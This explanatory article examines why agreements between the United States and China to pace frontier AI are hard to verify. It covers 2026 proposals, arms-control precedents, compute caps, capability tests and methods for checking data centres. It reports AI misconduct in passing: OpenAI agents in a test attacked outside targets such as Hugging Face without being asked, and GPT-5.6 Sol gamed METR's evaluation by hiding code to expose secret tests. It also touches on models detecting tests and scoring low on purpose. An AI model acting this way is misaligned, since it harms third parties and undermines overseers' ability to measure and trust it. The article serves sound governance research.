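# Agreements between major powers to pace AI development: why they are hard to verify, and how a stated position differs from a binding commitment

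## What a pacing agreement is and who has proposed one

A pacing agreement would be a deal between rival states, in practice the United States and China, to limit how fast their most capable AI systems advance. Both governments say that AI must stay under human control, but as of late November 2026 no pacing agreement between them was in force. The reasons are partly political and partly practical. Even if both governments wanted to slow down, each would need a way to know that the other was slowing down too. Neither needs to know this to say that humans should stay in charge, because that statement doesn't limit what either state can develop.

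### Pacing and its neighbours

*How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, defines "pacing the frontier" as moderating when AIs above a set capability level come into being in a given jurisdiction. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses the phrase more loosely to mean that training and technical progress continue, but companies take adequate time to make their models safe and outside evaluators confirm that they have. A treaty based on the first definition would need a measure of capability, while one based on the second would need somebody to judge how much time is adequate. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier at all, though he still preferred pacing to a pause.

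A pause is a pacing agreement that sets the permitted speed to zero for a time. A permanent ban has no end date, and it usually names something that nobody may build. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, a September post on the blog Noahpinion, reported that Senator Bernie Sanders was drafting a bill to ban "superintelligence" permanently, with 20-year prison sentences for people who work on it. A moratorium falls somewhere between a pause and a permanent ban. The Future of Life Institute had gathered over 50,000 signatures for a moratorium on superintelligence, according to the Center for AI Safety.

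Rules on how AI is used differ from pacing agreements because they don't limit its development. Two states could ban AI assistance with biological weapons and still improve their models at full speed. An incident hotline, like the one Washington and Beijing plan, restricts even less. It would let each government tell the other that something had gone wrong, which may be useful, but it would not make any laboratory delay training a model.

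### Frontier AI, compute, training and inference

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Because models keep improving, a treaty limit based on this year's best model would soon cover ordinary ones.

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train or run a model. They count it in chips or in operations. One FLOP (floating-point operation) is a single piece of arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point, such as one multiplication. If, for example, a training run takes 10^26 FLOP and each chip performs 10^15 FLOP per second, ten thousand chips running at peak speed would need about 116 days, and a hundred thousand would need under twelve. Real chips run well below their peak, so real runs take longer, but a developer with fewer chips can still reach the same total by training for longer.

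Training produces or improves a model by adjusting billions of its internal numbers until it predicts its data, or performs its tasks, better than before. Inference, which can often be done on the same chips, is running the finished model to get an answer, a piece of code or a plan.

Pacing AI development now means accounting for inference as well as training, more so than a few years ago. Models write code and run experiments for the people who build their successors, and that work is largely inference. Taken to its limit, this trend leads to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor with no human in the loop. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a small example of models doing research. Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed roughly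 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of compute. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. But $18,000 is a very small compute budget for this industry, and a cap on large training runs would not restrict work of that size.

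### The proposals of 2026

The report that contains this experiment came out on 4 June, which the Council on Foreign Relations called arguably the most important date in a busy month for Anthropic. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote it for the Anthropic Institute. Their case for urgency rests on Anthropic's measurements of its own product. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026, and the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that the second figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The critics in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* were not persuaded that self-improvement is close.

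Favaro and Clark want the world to be able to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development. They write that Anthropic would expect to do so itself if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, a condition that nobody can yet meet. Several well-funded laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to check the others. Somebody would also have to decide what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates, which Favaro and Clark do not specify. They compare the task with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the American–Soviet agreement on missiles, and add that such regimes took decades to build. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai described the report as a public call for a global pause. That overstates the report's position, which is that the world should have the option to pause.

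The employees' letter "Pacing the Frontier" followed on 28 July. Simon Willison counted 1,324 signatures from people at frontier AI companies, including Amodei, Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026) and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, published by The Decoder, points out that they did not ask for a stop or a pause. Anthropic endorsed the letter as a company and tied it to its own report in a statement reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* by the newsletter writer thezvi.

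Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) names the reason people who think the pace is dangerous don't just slow down. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but if both defect, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. A lab that slows down alone falls behind while the others continue. Favaro and Clark had made the same point in June, that if one company paused tomorrow, the main effect would be a different front-runner.

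By September Amodei wanted more than tools, and in his essay he argues that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gives two reasons. The first is that AI development had sped up sharply since the summer because AI was helping to build AI. The second is that in July, during a test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including the model-hosting company Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm that behaved no better could take over much of the internet.

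His plan has three steps. First, companies admit embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with roughly the access of an employee. Anthropic has committed to do this on its own. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out the possible agreements he describes with China, from narrowest to broadest. The narrowest include a ban on AI help with biological weapons and a requirement to test powerful models before release. A mutually agreed "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement would go further. The broadest is a full pause, which he thinks unlikely because compliance would be so hard to verify.

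Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, summarises the condition that governs all of this, which is that democracies can slow down only by the amount of the lead that American companies hold over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If that lead were nine months, American laboratories could spend a total of nine months on caution before a Chinese project that had never slowed caught up. This is why a plan for going slower also contains tighter export controls on chips and measures against model theft, since a longer lead allows a longer slowdown. It is also why Amodei would want an agreement with Beijing to slow Chinese laboratories as well, so that the lead would stop shrinking.

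Critics have attacked this part of the essay, with some reason. Bauschard asks what the lead is in, since one country may have the better model and the other the better factories. He also warns that an overwhelming American advantage could make Beijing think it is running out of time to act. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares the essay with a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models the race as a game between two players. In one of the model's scenarios, "Subversion", the leader pauses while the laggard sprints. That situation ends when the laggard comes to see catastrophe as more harmful, but cutting its chip supply does not end it. If that is right, Amodei's plan relies on the wrong kind of pressure, though a game with four parameters can hardly settle a question about two real governments.

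Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to who is proposing the slowdown. Anthropic is winning the race that its chief executive wants to slow, and it is preparing to sell shares to the public. That is a good reason to scrutinize terms that would preserve the current order of competitors, as the lead condition would, but it has less bearing on whether a training run is easy to hide.

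Think tanks made more modest proposals. The Center for American Progress expected no treaty from the US–China talks planned for September but urged both sides to start discussing how to moderate the speed of development. IFP, another Washington policy group, wanted the two governments to use the same channel to prepare verification measures. The first official replies to Amodei were discouraging. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown and the Chinese state newspaper Global Times attacked Amodei's essay.

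In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) now proposes that legislation include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He restates the China step as coordination on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He also calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", which is in tension with the June report, in which his company expected to join a temporary pause if others verifiably did. One can reconcile the two, since the June offer was conditional and the condition remains unmet, but a Chinese official reading both could reasonably wonder whether the offer still stands.

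### Why verification might be hard

Anthropic's argument about verification takes up only a few lines of the June report and combines several claims. They are treated separately here because each could be wrong independently of the others. The first three claims are Anthropic's. The fourth comes from the essay in The New Indian Express and logically precedes the others.

1. Training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos. A silo is a structure with one purpose. A training run is something that happens for a few weeks or months inside a building that may have other reasons to exist.
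2. The inputs are general-purpose. Chips, electricity and engineers also serve search engines, weather forecasts and ordinary chatbots, so a state that owns them has not thereby broken any promise.
3. Whoever defects quietly may inherit the lead. If one side stops and the other secretly carries on, the cheat could come out ahead in the technology that both had thought too dangerous to rush.
4. The thing that the agreement limits must be observable at all. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 covered nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other states could detect from a distance, and left out underground tests, which they could not. Amodei's model for a speed limit is SALT, the American–Soviet talks that capped missiles. A satellite can count missiles. Nobody has an instrument that reads off a rate of self-improvement, and from outside, a data centre training its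 successor looks the same as one answering questions about recipes.

Anthropic also treats detectability as a lower standard than verifiability. Detection requires only a sign that a rival may be cheating, while verification requires enough evidence to judge whether the rival is keeping its word, including enough to clear an honest one.

Let *p* be the chance that the other side catches a breach in time to respond, *G* the gain from cheating undetected and *C* the loss from getting caught. A cheater gains on average when (1 − *p*)*G* is greater than *pC*, which means *p* is less than *G*/(*G* + *C*). To deter cheating, the chance of detection must therefore exceed 50% if the gain equals the loss, and 90% if the gain is nine times the loss. Easy concealment and general-purpose inputs lower *p*, while the prospect of inheriting the lead raises *G* and therefore the chance of detection needed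 for deterrence.

*G* is a belief, and governments will differ on it. A government convinced that whoever wins AI wins everything will put it very high. A government that expects a secretly trained system to escape its control may put it at near zero or below, and would then have little reason to cheat even if nobody were watching. Anthropic writes that the defector "could" inherit the lead.

The next four sections test the premises in turn. Observability comes first because inspectors cannot enforce a limit on something no one can measure, however much access a government gives them.

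## What verification has to show, and which limits can be observed

An inspector who counts 20,000 chips in a data centre can't tell from the count alone whether the owner is keeping a promise, because that depends on what the owner promised and what the chips are doing. Several steps lie between her count and any consequence for cheating, and an agreement can fail at each of them.

### From an observation to a response

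Monitoring means collecting observations, such as chip counts, satellite photographs or computer logs. Verification means using those observations as evidence of whether a party is keeping a particular promise. A government then makes a judgement of compliance, deciding whether the other party has broken its word. Enforcement is what happens to a party in breach.

In American arms control, different people handled these steps. When the Senate considered START, the treaty that cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence assessed how well the United States could monitor it, while the Foreign Relations Committee reviewed the treaty as a whole. *The Verification Issue*, a critique of earlier agreements published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, complained that supporters of those agreements had treated the ability to observe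 as nearly the same as the ability to detect cheating.

Judgement is a separate step because people can agree on the observations and still disagree about what they mean. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. In *Presidential Report to the Congress*, Hafemeister (2005) describes the dispute over Soviet compliance from his time as the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing. In 1987 six American agencies split three to three on whether the Soviets had probably broken the cap. They disagreed about one number, a correction for the different geology of the American and Soviet test sites. President Reagan broke the tie by charging the Soviets with a "likely" violation. Measurements at the Soviet site in 1988 favoured the opposing view, and President Bush withdrew the charge in 1990. Hafemeister thinks politics shaped the original finding,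 because the charge relieved pressure on the United States to join a complete test ban.

Enforcement can come years after a violation is found. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Foreign Service Journal (2020) reports that on-site inspections ended in May 2001, as the treaty provided, and that Washington became aware of Russia's compliance problem only after 2010. The State Department found Russia in violation in its reports for 2014 through 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2017). The United States withdrew in August 2019. Five years between a finding and a response may be tolerable for missiles, but a response that slow would be useless against a rival a few months behind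 in AI.

### The standard of effective verification

The American officials who defended the INF Treaty claimed that it allowed "effective verification", a lower standard than exposing every hidden missile. Paul Nitze, Reagan's senior adviser on arms control, gave the fullest statement of that standard. He explained it to the National Press Club on 15 December 1987, a week after the signing, in a speech that the CIA kept in the file for its *DDCI STATEMENT BEFORE THE SENATE SELECT COMMITTEE ON INTELLIGENCE* (1988). At the Senate hearings, in a definition that Hafemeister quotes, he said that if the other side exceeds the treaty's limits in any militarily significant way, the United States must be able to detect it in time to respond effectively and "deny the other side the benefit of the violation".

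So the violation has to be big enough to matter, and the discovery has to come early enough to be of use. Nitze conceded that only inspections at any time and in any place, with no right of refusal, would offer hope of a guarantee against hidden missiles. Washington did not want Soviet inspectors to have that right on American soil. But a few hidden missiles would do Moscow little good, because the Soviets could not test them, train troops to use them or maintain bases for them without American intelligence noticing. *INF TREATY SAFEGUARDS UNPRECEDENTED* (Belcher, 1988) reports that Nitze told senators Moscow could keep a significant secret force "only at great cost and risk". That May, Secretary of State George Shultz likewise said there was no such thing as "absolute, 100% verification", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Way Clear for Final Senate Debate on INF Pact*.

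Later events partly support Nitze. The Soviets destroyed 1,846 missiles, and Hafemeister judges that the six violations on the official American list were mostly sloppiness. But East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had 72 undeclared Soviet-made SS-23 missiles, and the United States found out in early 1990 because East Germany announced that it was getting rid of its share. In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker added to Nitze's definition that verification should also detect patterns of marginal violations that pose no immediate risk.

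The standard applies to AI, but some of the reasons for confidence do not. Nitze's argument relied on what a cheating state must do after hiding a missile, such as test-flying it. A state that secretly trains a model can test and use it in the same building, so there may be no equivalent of the test flight.

The INF Treaty also banned a whole class of missile, so a single sighting in the wrong place was evidence of a breach. Nitze said that START would need broader inspections because it would limit numbers instead of banning systems. An agreement to slow AI development without stopping it has the same difficulty as START, since each side may keep training models and a training run would not by itself be evidence of a breach. A full pause would be closer to the INF case, although the chips would stay in place for inference.

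Nobody has settled what counts as a significant violation in AI. One reasonable answer is any violation that could erase the other side's lead before that side reacts.

### Two illustrative calculations

The numbers in the next two examples are invented, except for the estimate of the lead.

Suppose inspectors visit every quarter and each visit has a 50% chance of catching a violation in progress. If the violation starts just after a visit, inspectors take an average of 1/0.5 = 2 quarters to discover it. The chance that two visits in a row miss it is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%.

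In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Quarterly visits would then be less effective than the 25% figure suggests. The second visit comes at the end of month six, when the lead is gone, so only discovery at the first visit leaves time to respond. The chance of detection under Nitze's standard is therefore 50%. By the deterrence rule given earlier, that would deter only a state that expects to lose more from getting caught than it would gain from cheating.

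If inspectors visited monthly, and each visit had an independent 50% chance of finding a violation, the chance of discovery within three months would rise to 87.5%. Independence is an optimistic assumption. Suppose half of all violations happen at sites the inspectors know, where they always find them, and the other half at sites they never visit. The first visit would then catch half of the violations, and even daily visits would catch no more.

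The other calculation is about false alarms. Suppose 5% of states cheat, and an alarm goes off for 80% of cheating states and 10% of honest ones. Out of 1,000 states, 50 would cheat and 40 of those would set off the alarm, as would 95 of the 950 honest states.

P(cheating | alarm) = 40 / (40 + 95) ≈ 30%

So about seven in ten alarms would be false. Requiring a second, independent check with the same error rates to confirm each alarm would raise the chance that an alarm is correct from 30% to about 77%, but the two checks together would catch only 32 of the 50 cheats. Cutting the false alarm rate of a single check from 10% to 1% would help more. About 81% of its alarms would then be correct, and it would still catch 40 of the 50 cheats.

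An agreement between the United States and China has only two parties, so the 5% here is one government's estimate, before the alarm went off, of how likely the other was to be cheating. A government that started at 50% would put the probability at 89% after the same alarm. Two officials with identical data could therefore disagree in good faith.

### Chips

Chips are easier to count than anything else an agreement might limit. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, write that inspectors could start immediately with low-tech methods, such as visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. Most of the other methods they review would need years of research first.

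One new chip may be as fast as several old ones, so inspectors need a common unit. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues use the H100-equivalent, the speed of one Nvidia H100, which they put at 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers. They count computing capacity because AI chips are not sharply distinct from other chips.

A cap on chips restricts training, experiments and inference all at once, including the inference now used for AI research, which is an advantage people tend to overlook. But it restricts ordinary services just as much, and a state that stays under the cap can move chips from serving customers to training a successor model without changing the count. The count also excludes any chips the state never declared.

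### Compute per training run

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They use compute as a proxy for capability because a developer can estimate compute in advance. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) chooses compute for similar reasons and points out that the European Union's AI Act already uses a compute threshold.

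The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues shows how to turn such a limit into something countable. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, and their numbers are accordingly low:

- A state may not permit any training run above 10^24 FLOP.
- It may not permit more than 10^23 FLOP of post-training, which is further training of an existing model. This rule covers the 50 to 100 models that had already passed 10^24 by mid-2025.
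- Developers must report any run above 10^22 FLOP beforehand, with its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing.
- Any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared facility open to monitoring.

The cluster rule supports the training limits. Somebody who obeys it by using 16 H100s, running at half of their peak speed with 8-bit numbers, would pass the reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days but would need two years to reach the banned threshold of 10^24. The definitions are also meant to close loopholes. Chips in different buildings count as one cluster if the links between them are fast enough, and owners may not move chips between sites to defeat monitoring.

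By 2025 standards these limits amount to a halt. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art at the time, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. A pacing agreement could keep the same structure with higher limits, or with limits that rise on a schedule.

The scheme also depends heavily on finding hidden chips. A thousand undeclared H100s, running under the same conditions, would complete a training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's in about 35 days, which is short enough to fit between two quarterly inspections.

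Scher and colleagues cite the 150-kiloton cap on nuclear tests as a precedent and suggest that numerical caps prevent disputes over interpretation. But Hafemeister reports that the agencies agreed on the number in the treaty and fought over how to convert a measurement into kilotons. FLOP totals also require a conversion. An inspector multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the hours they ran and the share of peak speed they reached. If she estimates that share at 30% and it was 50%, the real total is two-thirds higher than her estimate. A developer could also do many runs just below 10^22 FLOP, each legal without a report. Baker wanted verification to catch this kind of marginal pattern.

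MIRI's *Summary*, a plain-language guide to the work of Scher and Thiergart, calls training compute a useful but imperfect proxy for the pace of progress. The compute needed for a given level of ability keeps falling, so a fixed cap on training compute would slow progress without stopping it. A cap would also miss research done through inference, such as Anthropic's $18,000 experiment. Scher and colleagues accept that governments would have to control inference too once models can automate much of AI development, and that their draft concentrates on preventing training.

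### Measured capability

A limit on capability would apply directly to what worries people, if somebody could measure capability. One of the best-known measures is the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that tests frontier models. METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks and works out the length of task it can complete half the time, based on how many hours the task would take a skilled human. A treaty could in principle forbid models with a time horizon above a set number of hours.

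In June METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On its standard agent setup, METR detected cheating at a higher rate than with any public model it had tested. In one case the model revealed a task's secret tests by hiding code in its intermediate submissions, and in another it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts.

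| How METR scored the cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the lowest figure places the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model from Anthropic, while the highest is nearly seven weeks of full-time human work. If a treaty had set the limit at 24 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have complied under the usual rule and exceeded the limit under either of the others.

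Negotiators could remove one source of dispute by fixing the scoring rule in advance, but that wouldn't narrow the interval of 5 to 40 hours, which contains the imaginary limit. To judge the model's overall level, METR relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the state of the art and would not enable fully automated AI research. This conclusion is sensible, but a rival government would be unlikely to accept it as proof.

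Companies usually want their models to score high, but under a treaty, a state near a legal limit would want low scores, and models are increasingly able to detect when they are being tested. Evaluators can show that a model has an ability by getting it to perform, but they have no reliable way to show that it lacks one. They also need access to the model. OpenAI granted METR access under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's text. METR reports that this review changed none of its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

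Capability tests may be more useful for adjusting another limit than as the limit itself. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose lowering the compute threshold whenever a model reaches a given score with less compute than earlier models needed. A test error would then make the threshold somewhat too high or too low, and nobody would have to accuse a government of cheating based on one disputed score.

### Research activity

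Better methods can raise a model's abilities without more chips, so developers could get around an agreement that limits only compute. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, lists 28 possible mechanisms for verifying a ban on some kinds of AI research. Eight concern covert projects, twelve concern organisations that have declared themselves, five concern the use of declared chips, and three aim to stop dangerous models and knowledge from spreading. Scher says five of the 28 are not verification in the usual sense, because they prevent violations or encourage compliance instead of producing evidence.

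The hardest problem for inspectors is that research can require very little equipment. Scher cites a study by his colleague Peter Barnett of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out around half of these methods with fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or about 10^21 FLOP. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. The draft agreement would not require anyone to declare one, since eight chips is half the permitted cluster and 10^21 FLOP is a tenth of the reporting threshold. Because such work could continue without breaking the draft's compute rules, the draft also restricts research.

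Some of this work must later become visible, because many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, and a developer must eventually test a new method at scale to know whether it matters. A covert group with few chips might use a big declared cluster for that test. Inspectors who review the training code there could look for methods that nobody had published or approved, and finding one would be evidence of forbidden research. Such a large-scale test is the closest thing in AI to the missile test that Nitze counted on. This kind of inspection fails against a state with a large secret data centre, which Scher regards as the hardest problem.

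Inspectors could also focus on people. Scher thinks thousands or tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to frontier AI, few enough that inspectors could interview them and that a defector might have useful information. He recommends secure channels and rewards for whistleblowers, modelled on an American programme for reporting securities fraud that has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. For declared organisations, he prefers automated review of code and model outputs, which could flag violations without exposing trade secrets to foreign inspectors.

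Scher guesses that making the research a crime would cut the effort to 1–10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. The estimate is plausible for companies and universities, but it has little bearing on a secret government project, because the state that ordered the project would also decide whom to prosecute.

Automating AI research makes monitoring people less useful for detecting covert projects. A covert project today needs experts as well as compute, and experts talk, change jobs and have families, all of which make the project harder to hide. Once models can do the research, a project may need only compute. One consolation, according to Scher, is that closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring people.

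Scher's paper does not settle which research a treaty would forbid, and without that definition an inspector has nothing to count. Researchers would be tempted to relabel their work to avoid a narrow definition, while a broad one would put a large part of computer science under surveillance. Scher warns that governments could use such surveillance powers for political repression, and he is uncertain how easy a ban on research would be to verify.

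### Release of models

Anyone can see when a company puts a model on sale or publishes its weights, the numbers that make it work. An agreement on release dates would therefore need few inspectors, though someone would have to check that the company had not given customers private access. The agreement could also give evaluators time to test a model before the public gets it.

A limit on releases would do much less to slow development, because companies use their models before they sell them. METR's report, for example, mentions incidents that OpenAI found by monitoring its internal deployments. A laboratory that agreed to delay a release by a year could spend that year using the model to build the next one, and outsiders would know less about its progress. The Partial Test Ban Treaty left a similar gap by allowing underground tests.

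The easiest limits to observe are the least closely tied to the pace of AI development. The ratings in the table are rough judgements based on the assumption that a state lets inspectors into the sites it has declared.

| Limit | What an inspector could count | How observable | How closely it tracks the pace of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | H100-equivalents at declared sites | High at declared sites; low for small hidden clusters | Medium: it restricts training, experiments and inference, but not better methods |
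| Compute per training run | FLOP, worked out from chips, hours and logs | Medium: it requires access and a disputable conversion | Medium, and falling as methods improve and inference matters more |
| Measured capability | Scores on agreed tests | Low to medium: only for models the state hands over, and scoring can change the result | High in principle; unreliable with the tests of 2026 |
| Research activity | Code, experiments, staff and their testimony | Low: much of it needs very few chips | High, if negotiators can define the research |
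| Release of models | Dates of public release | High | Low: internal use continues |

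## Checking what known data centres are doing

Anthropic's premise that AI's inputs are general-purpose is true of chips. Counting a site's chips shows how much computing it could do, but not whether they were used to train a model, serve customers or run analysis for an intelligence agency.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that inspectors can check a cap on how many chips a state owns without knowing what the chips do. They only need to count the chips and establish that the state has no others hidden elsewhere. A limit on compute per training run is harder to check because a site that obeys it and a site that breaks it can contain identical equipment, so inspectors need evidence of how the chips are used.

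### What inspectors would have to establish

The scheme that Baker and colleagues set out, in a RAND working paper that had not yet gone through formal peer review, begins with a declaration. Whoever runs a large site reports confidentially what the chips did. Suppose a company reports that over three months its 20,000 chips trained one model, tested whether that model could help someone make a biological weapon, and otherwise served customers. Inspectors would have to establish that:

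- The declaration is accurate. The model really came from the code, data and training run that the company described.
- The declared work follows the rules. An honest report can still describe a violation, such as a training run above the agreed limit.
- The declaration is complete. The reported work accounts for nearly all the computing that the site did, which leaves no room for a second large project.

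Inspectors would also have to rule out hidden sites, which takes different methods. A state that wants to cheat will choose the method inspectors are least likely to detect. If they would catch 95% of false declarations but only 40% of unreported projects, the chance of catching a violation is therefore roughly 40%. By the deterrence rule given earlier, that is too low to deter cheating even when a state stands to lose as much as it would gain.

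Baker and colleagues apply all this to "large-scale" computing, which they define as thousands of high-end chips working for several months. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would have inspectors monitor any cluster of more than 16 H100s. Many of the methods below rely on samples and estimates, and a project that small could fall within their margins of error. These methods therefore suit a pacing agreement that limits the largest projects much better than a near-total halt.

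Work that has nothing to do with AI also needs an explanation if it runs on AI chips. An operator could move it to ordinary processors, or show it to the inspectors if it isn't sensitive. Inspectors could rerun parts of a physics simulation to check it. They can check cryptocurrency mining from its results, which take a huge amount of computation to find but almost none to confirm. They can also learn a little from whether a claim is plausible. Baker and colleagues remark that a major AI company claiming to have spent $1 billion of compute on weather simulations could look suspicious.

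### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues sort the possible evidence into six "layers". Each could in principle cover every task on its own, so using several would provide backup.

| Layer | Where the evidence comes from | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| On-chip security features | The AI chip keeps signed records of its own work | Commercial versions, too insecure for rivals to rely on |
| Network taps | Separate devices record data moving between machines | Similar technology in other uses; methods for analysing the data are incomplete |
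| Analogue sensors | Instruments measure power use and other physical signs | Ordinary meters; methods for interpreting the readings are incomplete |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations deliberately | Usable now |
| Interviews with personnel | Employees reveal violations through what they say | Usable now |
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted signals and cyber operations | In use now |

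The layers that states could use immediately all depend on people. Large AI projects involve many people. OpenAI listed 85 core contributors to GPT-4, Meta listed 222 for Llama 3, and Google DeepMind listed 712 for Gemini. But a government could give the secret part of a project to a few loyal, closely watched employees, and Baker and colleagues called the effectiveness of all three personnel layers unclear. They expected that the technical layers could still be circumvented until research had made substantial progress.

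### One check, step by step

The most developed idea for checking declared work is to rerun some of it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that would supply the evidence for this. The gateway relies on hashes, which are short strings computed from data. The same data always gives the same hash, any change gives a different one, and nobody can feasibly recover the data from its hash.

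1. The data centre does its work, and the operator keeps the full records, including inputs, outputs and settings.
2. The gateway sits on the cables between the chips and the outside world and hashes the traffic. Only the hashes go to the inspectors. From then on, the operator can't substitute different records, because their hashes wouldn't match.
3. Later, the inspectors choose some hashes at random and ask for the records behind them.
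4. The operator sends those records to a separate computing facility that both sides trust. Computers there hash the records again to confirm that they are the originals.
5. The facility reruns the declared work. It might give the declared model the same prompt and compare the new answer with the recorded one.
6. The facility tests whether the work followed the agreement's rules and releases a short result, perhaps only a pass or a fail.

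Cankaya and colleagues design the gateway and leave the rerunning and the compliance tests to others.

Random sampling makes this affordable. If a fraction *q* of the records is false and inspectors check *k* of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*

If 0.1% of the records are false, inspectors who check 3,200 of them have a 96% chance of finding a false one. The total number of records makes no difference, so a huge data centre needs no more checks than a small one. A smaller violation takes more checks to find, about 32,000 for the same 96% chance if only 0.01% of the records are false. Sampling can only test records that exist, so it doesn't show whether the site also did undeclared work.

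To check a training run, inspectors would rerun parts of it, each from one saved copy of the unfinished model to the next. If a developer saved 1,000 copies at equal intervals, rerunning 20 of these parts would take about 2% of the original compute. A match with the later copy shows that the declared steps lead from one copy to the next. It doesn't fully prove that the developer made the model that way, so Baker and colleagues would add tests such as checking whether the run began from random numbers and took its data in a random order. Researchers have tried these tests in only a few experiments.

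### What each side learns

The inspectors receive the hashes, their arrival times and the results of the checks. They don't see the model's weights, its training data, the company's code or the customers' prompts. The operator learns which records the inspectors chose. It doesn't have to learn which tests the facility ran, which matters because a developer who knew the tests could train a model to pass them.

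All of this depends on the facility. Baker and colleagues describe a version in which the inspectors supply and secure the computers, while the operator's side controls the room and everything that leaves it. Guards would check that departing staff carried no storage devices, and the walls might need shielding against radio signals. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes a neutral data centre that the parties build, maintain and secure together. It also lists a realistic plan for such a facility among the research still to be done.

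The facility can most easily repeat a computation on the type of chip that first ran it, but a company from one of the two rival countries may have designed that chip, and the other country may suspect a hidden function. The facility could instead use software to imitate the chip. One expert told Baker and colleagues that this is on the order of 10,000 times less efficient, so it would be practical only for very small samples.

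### Getting the same answer twice

Inspectors who repeat an honest operator's computation may not get exactly the same result, because computers round their results. If a machine keeps three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, since the machine rounds each 4 away, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. An AI chip splits a sum among many small processors, and the order in which they finish can change the total slightly. Inspectors would therefore have to accept small differences, which would make it harder to tell a false record from an honest one.

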